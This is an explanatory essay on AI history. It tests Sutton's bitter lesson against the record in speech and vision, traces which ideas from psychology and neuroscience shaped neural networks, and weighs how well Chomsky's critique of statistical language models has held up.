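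Hearsay-II had separate modules for syllables, words, grammar and so on, which shared their guesses through a common "blackboard". Harpy's designers compiled what they knew about grammar and pronunciation into a single network of about 15,000 states. The program then searched the network for the path that best matched the sound, keeping only the most promising paths as it went. The network idea came from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system based on a hidden Markov model, but Harpy dropped Dragon's probabilities for moving from one state to the next. Harpy, the winner, was therefore another hybrid, which applied a general search method to knowledge that people had written down.

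The statistical approach won later, largely through Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, such as parts of phonemes. Each state has certain probabilities of producing particular sounds and of leading to particular other states, and a training program estimates these probabilities from recordings. To recognise an utterance, the system looks for the word sequence *W* that best explains the sound *A*, which means the one with the highest value of

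*P*(*A* | *W*) × *P*(*W*)

The first factor is the probability of the sound given the words. The second, *P*(*W*), is the probability that someone would say those words, which IBM's researchers estimated by counting short word sequences in large collections of text. "I scream" and "ice cream" sound nearly the same, but only "ice cream" is likely after "a bowl of". *P*(*W*) is a language model in the modern sense, though a very simple one.

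Jelinek summed up the experience in a remark that people still use against linguists. It apparently dates from a workshop in 1988, and nobody wrote it down at the time. In the popular version, the recogniser improved every time Jelinek fired a linguist, though in a milder one it improved whenever a linguist left the group. Jelinek later gave a talk called "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists". The remark is an anecdote about a team that was changing many things at once, so we can't use it to measure how much linguistic knowledge hurt.

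IBM's systems also used linguistic knowledge. They needed an inventory of phonemes and a dictionary showing how to pronounce each word. Sutton is right that later systems relied on such knowledge less and less, and over some fifty years learning replaced nearly all of what researchers had built in about language. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts and has no pronunciation dictionary. It still has one simple fact about hearing built in, because its input uses the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human listeners hear them.

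### Computer vision

Sutton says early vision researchers told computers to look for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features. SIFT is a hand-designed method for describing a small patch of a picture by the directions in which its brightness changes. In 2012 a network called AlexNet entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the best rival, which used hand-designed features. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards for less than a week.

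AlexNet was a convolutional network, however, and Brooks made this his first objection to Sutton. In an ordinary network layer, every unit has a separate weight for every pixel, so a picture of 100 by 100 pixels feeding a layer of 10,000 units needs 100 million weights. A convolutional layer slides one small filter, perhaps three pixels by three, across the whole picture. It uses the same nine weights everywhere, so it can detect a pattern anywhere in the picture once it has learned to detect it in one place. Engineers designed the layer this way because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a photograph. Brooks thinks that making the network learn this would be pedantic and take vastly more computation.

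Convolution counts as built-in knowledge because designers use it to build a fact about pictures into the network. Sutton concedes that modern networks use "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but treats this as a small remainder. Yet later in the essay he tells researchers to stop building in simple ways to think about space and symmetries, and convolution is a simple way to think about both. The idea, which has roots in research on the visual cortex, contains nothing specific to cats or cars, so it is much smaller and more general than a list of what cats look like. A fair reading of his vision example is that one good assumption plus learning beat a long list of hand-made features.

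Brooks also wanted designers to build in more abilities, such as colour constancy, which lets people see a stop sign as red in sunlight and at dusk although the light reaching the eye is quite different. He blames the lack of it for a famous mistake, in which a network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. The researchers had worked out where to put the tape to fool the network, so the mistake is weak evidence about ordinary driving. Brooks's point about labels fits AlexNet better, since ImageNet existed only because thousands of paid workers had labelled its photographs.

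In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google removed convolution too. They cut each picture into square patches and fed these to a Transformer as if they were words. This "vision transformer" has to learn how patches relate to one another. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million pictures the two were roughly level, and with 300 million the vision transformer was ahead. Convolution seemed to help a lot when data were scarce, but to make no difference or even hurt when they were plentiful.

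*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), by Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, cast doubt on whether this was another case of the bitter lesson. Convolutional networks trained on a collection of about four billion images did about as well as vision transformers that had used similar amounts of computation. So with enough images, a network can learn to do as well without convolution's built-in assumption as with it. Sutton's argument also requires the assumption to hold networks back after that point, and there is little sign that it does.

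### Were these cases chosen because they fit?

Sutton presents his four fields as some of the most prominent examples of the lesson, so they may not be a fair sample. Nielsen mentions counterexamples. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator, and better mathematical understanding has improved the factoring of large whole numbers far more than faster chips have. One could reply that these aren't AI problems. Nielsen answers that this risks defining AI as whatever hand-designed methods do badly, which would make it almost impossible for Sutton to be wrong.

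A proper test would first choose fields without regard to which approach won, then compare the approaches over time, given equal resources. Nobody seems to have done this. For computer vision, *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) comes closest. It surveys about 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, a leading conference in the field. Three language models scored each paper, from its title and abstract, from 0 to 10 on five aspects of Sutton's advice, such as preferring learning to engineering.

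Scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search showed no such rise. Papers with higher total scores also tended to get more citations. In 2015, one extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations, and the scores accounted for 17% of the variation in citations between papers, the highest share in any year. That share was below 10% every year from 2018 onwards, and practically zero in 2021.

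The survey shows that vision researchers came to work as Sutton recommends. It is much weaker evidence that they were right to do so, because citations measure what other researchers found useful or fashionable, and deep learning was both in 2015. The language models used for the scoring were also trained on text written after deep learning's success was widely known, and Yousefi and Collins had no human experts to check the scores against.

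### Where built-in structure still pays

In all four of Sutton's fields, data were plentiful or became so. They are not plentiful in lattice field theory, in which physicists simulate subatomic particles on a grid of points. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, quoted by Nielsen, considers some of the field's problems nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but solvable once designers build in the right symmetries. He suspects that without those symmetries, the need for data and computation may grow exponentially.

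Slow feedback can have a similar effect. *The FIL Hypothesis* describes the problem with a simple formula. If each test of a candidate solution takes time *τ*, and a team has total time *B* and can run *k* tests at once, it gets *M* = *kB*/*τ* tests. If each candidate works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

If one candidate in a thousand works and there is time for 100 tests, the chance of success is about 10%. If an expert's advice raises the share that work to one in fifty, the chance of success rises to 87%. The researchers tried using such advice to write small programs for graphics chips, where a test takes between two and 30 minutes. They made language models follow the order in which a human programmer works, getting the code to run, then making it correct, then making it fast. This beat the best existing methods with models of several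 sizes.

By the same formula, Sutton would still be right if the team had a hundred times as many machines, because it could then run 10,000 tests and even the unaided method would almost certainly succeed. Graphics chips are easy to buy in bulk, but a chemist whose synthesis takes a week would need a hundred laboratories for the same increase, so expert knowledge should keep its value for longer in chemistry.

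Even where text is plentiful, a single general design may not be the best one. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models on seven kinds of data, including web pages, program code and school mathematics. They changed only the fixed function that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs and a similar function elsewhere in the network, tuning both to one kind of data. For all seven kinds, the functions tuned to that data beat the standard ones. The benefit often didn't carry over to other kinds, and functions tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language.

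Those models had at most 120 million parameters, so the advantage may shrink in large ones. Sutton could also welcome the result, because no expert on mathematics or English designed the special functions. Teney and colleagues started them as flat lines and let training find their shape, which took 128 numbers to describe. Sutton asks for this in his essay, where he writes that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us".

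## Which ideas about mind and brain went into modern AI?

The networks that won in Go, speech and vision descend partly from the work of psychologists and brain scientists. People often take this as proof that AI owes its success to the study of the mind. But engineers can borrow a word such as "neuron" or "attention" without borrowing any finding, and they can also arrive at a psychologist's method by themselves. To count as a contribution, an idea should do well on three questions:

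1. Did an idea about the mind or brain lead somebody to the method? The evidence is mostly citations and recollections, and recollections tend to be too neat.
2. Would the method have come anyway? Nobody can rerun history, but it probably would have if somebody with no interest in the brain invented the same thing independently.
3. Do current systems still use it?

Even Sigmund Freud has a claim here, since one inventor of backpropagation says that Freud's ideas led him to it.

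### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted to know how brains store what they learn. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) compared two answers. The brain might store coded images, from which anyone who knew the code could reconstruct the scene, or it might store only new connections, which make certain responses more likely. He took the second position, which he called "connectionist". He thought the most suggestive work was by the psychologist Donald Hebb and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had also written a book about the brain. Hebb had proposed in 1949 that the connection between two brain cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps make the other fire.

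A perceptron has a layer of light sensors, which feed a layer of "association" units through random, fixed connections. Adjustable connections lead from there to the response units. A unit fires if its inputs add up to more than a threshold. In the version textbooks now teach, training changes the adjustable weights like this:

new *w* = old *w* + (correct answer − actual answer) × *x*

The answers are 0 or 1, so the weights change only after a mistake. If a unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the weight from every active input goes up by 1, which makes the unit more likely to output 1 next time. According to the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for basic research with unexpected uses, Rosenblatt's program learned to distinguish cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after 50 trials.

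Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, calls the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and leaves its uses in pattern recognition to inventors. Around 1960, two engineers at Stanford, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, built a similar learning machine called Adaline. The essay *Backstory of Backpropagation* quotes Widrow recalling that he urged Rosenblatt to drop the random first layer and connect the pixels directly to the adjustable weights. Rosenblatt refused because he thought the retina was wired randomly. Widrow also remembered that Adaline retained the patterns they tried on both machines, while the perceptron forgot them.

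So engineers would have found a learning rule of this kind without Rosenblatt. They might not have thought to apply it to networks, since Widrow and Hoff were also imitating neurons, as the name Adaline ("adaptive linear neuron") indicates. Today's networks still consist of units that add up weighted inputs, but designers have dropped the random layer and the all-or-nothing firing.

### Seeing letters in words

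In the late 1970s the National Science Foundation gave Rumelhart and McClelland grants to study how people recognise letters. People identify a letter more accurately inside a familiar word than on its own, a puzzle that Rogers and McClelland (2014) describe in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*. In the theories of the time, the mind read in stages, finding the lines, then the letters, then the word. If each stage has to wait for the previous one, the mind recognises the word too late to help with the letters.

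Rumelhart and McClelland built a network in which units for lines, letters and words send signals both ways. Suppose a blot covers part of the last letter of WORK. The first three letters partly activate the unit for WORK, which sends activity back to the unit for K. The model gave results much like those of human readers. Other findings pointed in the same direction. In "The bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars", readers use what they know about birds to decide who has the binoculars, so grammar can't do its work without meaning. Exceptions to rules are also rarely complete exceptions: "kept" has an irregular vowel but ends much like a regular past tense. (A network that learned past tenses later became the main battleground between connectionists and their critics.)

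Hinton joined them and suggested a change that mattered more for engineering. In the letter model, each letter or word had its own unit. Hinton proposed representing a word as a pattern of activity across many units, each of which takes part in many words. Similar words can then have similar patterns, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others. Language models today represent each piece of text in this way, as a long list of numbers.

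None of the three was trying to found an industry. In Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), McClelland says, "I was never thinking about building an AI." Somebody would probably have found distributed representations anyway, because researchers on document search used statistical methods to reach something similar around 1990, though some of those researchers were also psychologists.

### Backpropagation

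A network with intermediate, or "hidden", layers raises a problem that Rosenblatt couldn't solve. When the output is wrong, which of the earlier weights are to blame? Backpropagation answers this with the chain rule of calculus. Let *y*ᵢ be the output of unit *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ the weight from unit *i* to unit *j*, *x*ⱼ the total input to *j*, and *L* the loss. The program first runs the network forwards and measures the loss. Then it works backwards, layer by layer:

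∂*L*/∂*x*ⱼ = ∂*L*/∂*y*ⱼ × *f*′(*x*ⱼ)

∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢⱼ = ∂*L*/∂*x*ⱼ × *y*ᵢ

∂*L*/∂*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ ∂*L*/∂*x*ⱼ × *w*ᵢⱼ

The first line uses *f*′, the slope of the unit's fixed function, to convert blame for the unit's output into blame for its input. The second gives the blame for each weight, which gradient descent needs. The third passes blame back to the previous layer.

Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 to a hidden unit, and then through a weight of 2 to the output. If *f* leaves numbers unchanged, the output is 1. If it should have been 0, and the loss is half the squared error, the blame at the output is 1. The blame for the second weight is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The blame for the hidden unit is 1 × 2 = 2, so the blame for the first weight is 2 × 1 = 2. Lowering the first weight slightly therefore reduces the loss about four times as much as lowering the second by the same amount.

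Backpropagation finds the slope of the error with respect to every weight, using only a small multiple of the computation in a single run of the network, however many weights there are. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would also work, but a million weights would take a million runs. Nobody could train today's models without this reduction in computation.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made back-propagation famous. In one test they used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to name the relative. They trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. The inputs didn't label anyone's generation, but one hidden unit came to represent a person's generation and another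 the branch of the family. McClelland thinks demonstrations like this are what won people over.

The method was older. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) traces it through several fields. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, thought of it in 1970 as a way to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. Others used it for chemical processes and electronic circuits, Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, and none of these people needed a theory of the mind to do so.

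Paul Werbos credits Freud with the idea behind backpropagation. In *How Freud Gave Us Backpropagation and Links to Jung* (2025), he recalls Freud's idea that if a learned association leads from A to B, psychic energy flows back from B to A. Werbos replaced the energy with derivatives. He described the method in his 1974 Harvard thesis, where he applied it to forecasting nationalism. He wrote this recollection decades later, and his *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* (1988) emphasised the method's roots in numerical analysis and statistics. Both accounts can be right, since Freud could have given him the idea even if mathematics explains why it works.

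The psychologist Rumelhart reinvented backpropagation in 1982 without knowing about Werbos's work. He started from the engineer Widrow's rule for training a single layer and looked for a way to extend it to several. Hinton suggested making the reduction of error an explicit goal. Rumelhart and colleagues admit in their paper that the method is "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

Ideas about the brain may even have delayed backpropagation. In 1943 the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described neurons as all-or-nothing switches. A switch's output is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and the chain rule gives no gradient to pass back. Werbos and Davis (2016), in *Regular Cycles of Forward and Backward Signal Propagation in Prefrontal Cortex*, recount that when Werbos showed Minsky the method around 1970, Minsky objected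 that neurons are strictly binary. Hinton's students later refused to program backpropagation for much the same reason. *Backstory of Backpropagation* ranks this picture of the neuron second only to bad luck among the most likely reasons the pioneers missed the method.

### Elman's network and the next word

The networks of 1986 mostly took their whole input at once, whereas people hear a sentence one word at a time. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave a network a memory by feeding its hidden layer back to itself:

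*h*ₜ = *f*(*W* *x*ₜ + *U* *h*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the current word, *h*ₜ is the activity of the hidden layer, and *W* and *U* are tables of weights. Since *h*ₜ₋₁ depends on all the earlier words, the hidden layer can carry information about the whole sentence so far.

Jeffrey Elman, a linguist and cognitive scientist, trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word, as engineers now train language models. He used 10,000 short sentences made from 29 words, and gave each word an arbitrary code with no clue to its meaning, so the network could learn only from word order. He then compared the network's average hidden activity for each word. Nouns had grouped together, as had verbs, and the nouns had separated into living and lifeless things. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) had already shown that such a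 network could learn a small artificial grammar perfectly.

Elman's work is to some extent a direct ancestor of ChatGPT. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues used an Elman network as the language model in a speech recogniser and credited Elman. But word prediction already had a history outside psychology. The mathematician Claude Shannon studied the prediction of English text around 1950, and IBM's speech group was estimating word probabilities in the 1970s. Elman's more original finding was that prediction alone could teach a network something like grammatical categories. His looped connections have mostly disappeared from large language models, although some newer designs bring back a form of recurrence.

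### From the cat's cortex to convolution

From the late 1950s, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. The cells they called "simple" responded to an edge or bar at one angle in one place, while "complex" cells responded to the same angle anywhere within a somewhat larger area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in neighbouring places.

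Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this into a machine. His neocognitron, published in 1980, alternates layers of "S-cells", which respond to a small pattern, with layers of "C-cells", which respond if any of a group of neighbouring S-cells has responded. After each pair of layers, the pattern's exact position matters less, so the machine can still recognise a shifted or slightly distorted digit. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs combined a similar layout with backpropagation and trained the network to read handwritten postcodes. It misread 5% of about 2,000 new digits. AlexNet was a much larger network of the same family.

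In this case we can follow a finding about the brain almost step by step into a product. Engineers might have arrived at convolution without the cat experiments. They had been sliding filters over pictures for years, and in 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made units in different places share their weights so that a network could tell a T from a C wherever it appeared, an example that LeCun and colleagues cited. The many alternating layers of detection and pooling are harder to trace to any source other than the cortex. Convolution is still common in image software, although vision transformers do without it.

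### From conditioning to reinforcement learning

A dog that hears a bell before every meal soon salivates at the bell. Psychologists used to think that it was enough for the two to occur together. Then, in the late 1960s, Leon Kamin found that an animal that already expects a shock after a noise learns almost nothing about a light that he adds to the noise. The light comes just before the shock every time, but it adds no information. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a formula in which animals learn only when something surprises them:

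Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

*V* is the strength of the association between one signal and the outcome, and Δ*V* is its change on one trial. *λ* is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and Σ*V* is the total strength of all the signals present. *α* and *β* set the speed of learning. Suppose *αβ* is 0.5 and *λ* is 1. If a noise is presented alone, its *V* rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, then to 0.875. Once its *V* is close to 1, *λ* − Σ*V* is close to zero, so a light added to the noise gains almost no strength.

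Psychologists and engineers found this rule independently. Widrow and Hoff had published essentially the same rule for Adaline in 1960, and Rothschild quotes Rescorla calling the two rules "virtually identical".

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one moment, so it can't explain how a signal gains strength from a later signal. Sutton, who had taken his first degree in psychology, worked on this with Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts, and they arrived at temporal-difference learning. It compares each prediction with the next one:

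*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

new *V*(now) = old *V*(now) + *αδ*

*V* is now the total reward the learner expects from a situation onwards, *r* is the reward received on the way to the next situation, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *δ* is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things look than they did a moment ago.

Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, and then food arrives as a reward of 1 and the trial ends. Let *γ* be 1 and *α* be 0.5, and suppose the values of the light and the tone both start at zero.

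| Trial | *δ* when the tone follows the light | *V*(light) afterwards | *δ* when food follows the tone | *V*(tone) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, only the tone gains value. On the second, the tone already has value, so the light gains value from it, even though no food directly follows the light. In the same way, a program can learn the value of an early position in a board game from the position that comes next, without waiting for the end of the game.

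This idea also had precursors in engineering. In 1959, Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation a few moves later. The mathematician Richard Bellman had derived the equation that correct values must satisfy in the 1950s, and Werbos proposed in the 1970s that networks could learn an approximate solution to this equation, according to the National Space Society's *Paul Werbos Biography*. Sutton and Barto trace their field to two main sources, the psychology of animal learning and the theory of optimal control. The method would probably have been developed without the experiments on dogs, though perhaps later and in a different form.

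Neuroscientists then borrowed from AI. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that certain dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like *δ*. They fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. After training, they fire at the signal for the juice instead, and if the juice doesn't arrive, they briefly stop firing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that Sutton and Barto had described the mathematics years before this discovery.

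Current systems use temporal differences less than one might think. AlphaGo Zero learned its values from the final results of games. Some developers train language models by scoring several answers to the same question and rewarding the above-average ones. This method doesn't require the model to predict value.

### Replay

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. Successive frames look almost the same, and a network that trains on them in order tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. The program therefore stored its last million experiences and trained on random samples from them. It scored 317 on Breakout with this replay and 10 without it.

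Mnih and colleagues called this mechanism biologically inspired and cited research on memory. A theory that McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995 supports the comparison. They argued that the brain has two learning systems because a network that learns new things quickly also forgets old ones quickly. In their theory, the hippocampus stores each episode immediately and then replays it, mostly during rest and sleep, so that the cortex can learn slowly from a mixture of old and new. Recordings from rats had shown that cells that fired together during a run fired together again during sleep.

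But the engineering method, experience replay, came first. Long-Ji Lin introduced it at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1990s to help robots learn more from experience that is hard to collect, and DeepMind credited him in its 2013 report on the Atari program. Replay didn't come from the theory of memory, though the theory explains why it works and perhaps made DeepMind more confident in it.

### The transformer and other engineering

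The design behind today's language models came out of machine translation. Around 2014, translation programs used one recurrent network to encode a whole sentence as a fixed list of numbers and another to produce the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the second network use every word of the original and calculate a weight for each one. Bengio suggested the name "attention". In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention.

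In a transformer, each word produces three lists of numbers, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The network compares the query of one word with the keys of the others and mixes their values accordingly:

output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ is proportional to exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

The *a*s add up to 1, and *d* is the length of the lists. In "the dog barked because it was hungry", a large *a* for "dog" would bring information about the dog into the network's representation of "it". Vaswani and colleagues wanted to remove recurrence because it forces a computer to process words one after another, which uses graphics chips inefficiently. Their larger model learned to translate in three and a half days on eight chips.

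Psychologists had studied attention for a century, mostly as a bottleneck that lets people deal with only a little at a time. A transformer has nearly the opposite property, since it compares every word with every other. The one small human element came from Bahdanau, who has recalled thinking of how his eyes moved between the two texts when he did translation exercises at school. He made that observation about the mind without any help from cognitive science.

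Much else in current systems has no psychological source. Manufacturers developed graphics chips for video games. Adam, a popular training method that gives each weight its own step size, comes from numerical optimisation. Byte-pair encoding, which cuts text into the pieces that many language models process, started in 1994 as a way to compress files. The text comes largely from programs that copy web pages in bulk. These contributions matter. Backpropagation was well known by the late 1980s, and "we thought it would solve everything," Hinton told the Golden Goose Award, but it didn't transform AI until 2012, when he and his students had enough data and computing power.

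### Does neuroscience drive AI?

The best-known case that neuroscience has helped AI is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and a neuroscientist by training, and three colleagues. They argued that neuroscience had inspired new methods and given researchers more confidence in existing ones, since a method the brain uses is probably worth pursuing. Their examples include deep learning, reinforcement learning, attention and replay.

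Some of the examples are weak. Hassabis and colleagues write that the random firing of neurons motivated dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. But when Nitish Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues explained dropout in 2014, they compared it to sexual reproduction, which forces genes to work with many different partners. The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman reviewed the history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas mostly went from AI to brain research. Dopamine is a good example of this, though convolution is probably the best counterexample.

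The second claim, about confidence, is harder to dismiss. Confidence could explain why DeepMind used experience replay in 2013, twenty years after Lin did. But it was sometimes misplaced, as it was in all-or-nothing neurons and Rosenblatt's random layer.

### Verdicts

| Method | Did an idea about mind or brain lead to it? | Would it have come anyway? | Do current systems use it? | Contribution |
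|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Yes | The learning rule, yes; the network, perhaps not | Yes, without the thresholds and random layer | Strong |
| Distributed representations | Yes | Probably, some years later | Yes | Strong |
| Backpropagation | For Werbos; not for Linnainmaa | Yes, several people invented it | Yes, almost everywhere | Weak for the method, strong for its adoption |
| Elman's network | Yes | Probably | Next-word prediction, yes; the loop, rarely | Moderate |
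| Convolution | Yes | Probably, in a simpler form | Yes, mainly for images | Moderate to strong |
| Temporal-difference learning | Yes, along with control theory | Probably | Yes, but less in language models | Moderate |
| Replay | No, though a theory of memory encouraged its use | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Transformer | Only Bahdanau's schoolwork | Yes | Yes | Very weak |
| Chips, optimisers, data collection | No | Yes | Yes | None |

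The table probably understates how much psychologists contributed by continuing to work on neural networks. Between 1969 and 2012, networks seldom beat the alternatives, apart from a few uses such as reading handwriting, so an engineer who wanted results had good reason to give up on them. Widrow and Hoff did so in the 1960s. Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton carried on largely because they wanted to understand the brain, and a method that works poorly in products can still be interesting as a theory. Others might have returned to networks once computers were fast enough, but they would have had to start without 25 years of work on how to train them.

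## Did Chomsky's theory help build machines that use language?

Generative linguistics contributed almost nothing to neural networks, and early in his career Chomsky argued that statistics could not explain grammar. But computer scientists still use mathematical tools from his early work every day. For about thirty years, many of them expected to build translation and question-answering programs from hand-written grammar rules.

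### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, compared two strings of words:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. They read the first aloud with normal sentence intonation and the second like a list, and they find the first easier to remember. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that a statistical model would have to reject both as equally "remote" from English. Similarly, a speaker who has never heard "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile" knows immediately that only "whale" is grammatical there.

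The year before, Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, had described the kind of model he was attacking. It predicts each word from the few words before it, using frequencies in a sample of text. If it looks at only one previous word, the simplest estimate is

*P*(next word | previous word) = count of the pair / count of the previous word

The probability of a sentence is the product of these numbers. If "colorless green" never occurs in the sample, the whole sentence gets a probability of zero, and so does its reversal.

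Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out the hidden assumption that a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. Statisticians already knew this was false. In 1953 I. J. Good had published a method, partly due to Alan Turing, for reserving some probability for unseen events. Engineers now call this smoothing.

Pereira tested Chomsky's claim with a model that sorts words into hidden classes:

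*P*(next | previous) = Σ *P*(next | *c*) × *P*(*c* | previous)

The sum runs over 16 classes *c*, which the program infers from the text. Suppose one class consists mostly of nouns, and the program has learned that a word from this class often follows "green". It can then give "ideas" a reasonable probability after "green" even if it has never seen the two together. Classes also reduce the number of values the program has to learn. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of all pairs has 100 million entries, while the class model needs about 320,000. After training on newspaper text, Pereira's model gave Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal.

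The newspaper text used in the earlier test might have contained Chomsky's sentence. To rule this out, Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, repeated the test in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* with books printed between 1800 and 1954 and a cruder model that had no word classes. The sentence still came out about 10,000 times as probable as its reversal.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a defence of generative linguistics by Jordan Kodner and colleagues, says that the sentence was meant to show that grammar is independent of meaning. Chomsky did use it for that, and the tests don't affect that argument. But he also used it to argue against "any statistical model", and this second argument was wrong.

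Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, reads Chomsky more charitably, as saying that a learner that only records what it has heard can't go beyond it, so any theory of learning has to explain how people generalise. Pereira's classes are one simple way to generalise, so on this reading the two sides would agree. Chomsky did allow in a 1957 footnote that a better statistical approach was not unthinkable. But in 1969 he called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion, which is hard to read as a complaint about one crude model.

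### What survives of the argument

Chomsky also predicted that if somebody ranked strings of words by how closely they matched the statistics of English, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be scattered throughout the list. The prediction holds even for modern language models. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

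In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain why this has to happen. The probability of a string depends both on how likely people are to want to convey its message and on how likely they are to make a mistake in conveying it. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly talk about one moon.

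Researchers isolate grammar by using minimal pairs, which are two sentences with nearly the same message, only one of them grammatical. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 and a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of such pairs. When they mixed all the sentences together, no score based on probability came close to being a reliable test of grammar. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

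In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) object that minimal pairs isolate grammar only because the experimenter has excluded every other difference. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as one about craving "a glass of cold water", and altered each in several ways. "Water cold" broke the grammar, "cold tears" was odd but possible, and "cold laptops" made no sense. All eight models assigned lower probabilities to the senseless versions than to the ungrammatical ones. In seven of them, the probabilities of the odd versions did not differ reliably from those of the ungrammatical ones.

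So we can't conclude from a low probability that a sentence is ungrammatical. But the ungrammatical versions were also clearly less probable than the ordinary sentences, as we would expect if grammar is one of several influences on probability. Probability and grammaticality are different things, as Chomsky said, but he was wrong to infer that we can learn nothing about one from a model of the other.

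### Formal grammars and compilers

In the same early work, Chomsky compared three kinds of grammar by what each can describe. The simplest is a finite-state grammar, a machine that produces a word each time it moves from one internal state to another. Its current state is its only memory. In English, people can put sentences inside sentences. An "if" needs a "then", an "either" needs an "or", and each construction can contain the other. The machine has to keep track of every construction it has not yet completed. Chomsky showed that *m* nested dependencies require at least 2^*m* states, so ten of them require 1,024. English grammar sets no limit on the nesting, so no finite number of states is enough.

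A phrase-structure grammar instead builds sentences by rewriting symbols. Chomsky's own small example works roughly like this:

- Sentence → Noun phrase + Verb phrase
- Verb phrase → Verb + Noun phrase
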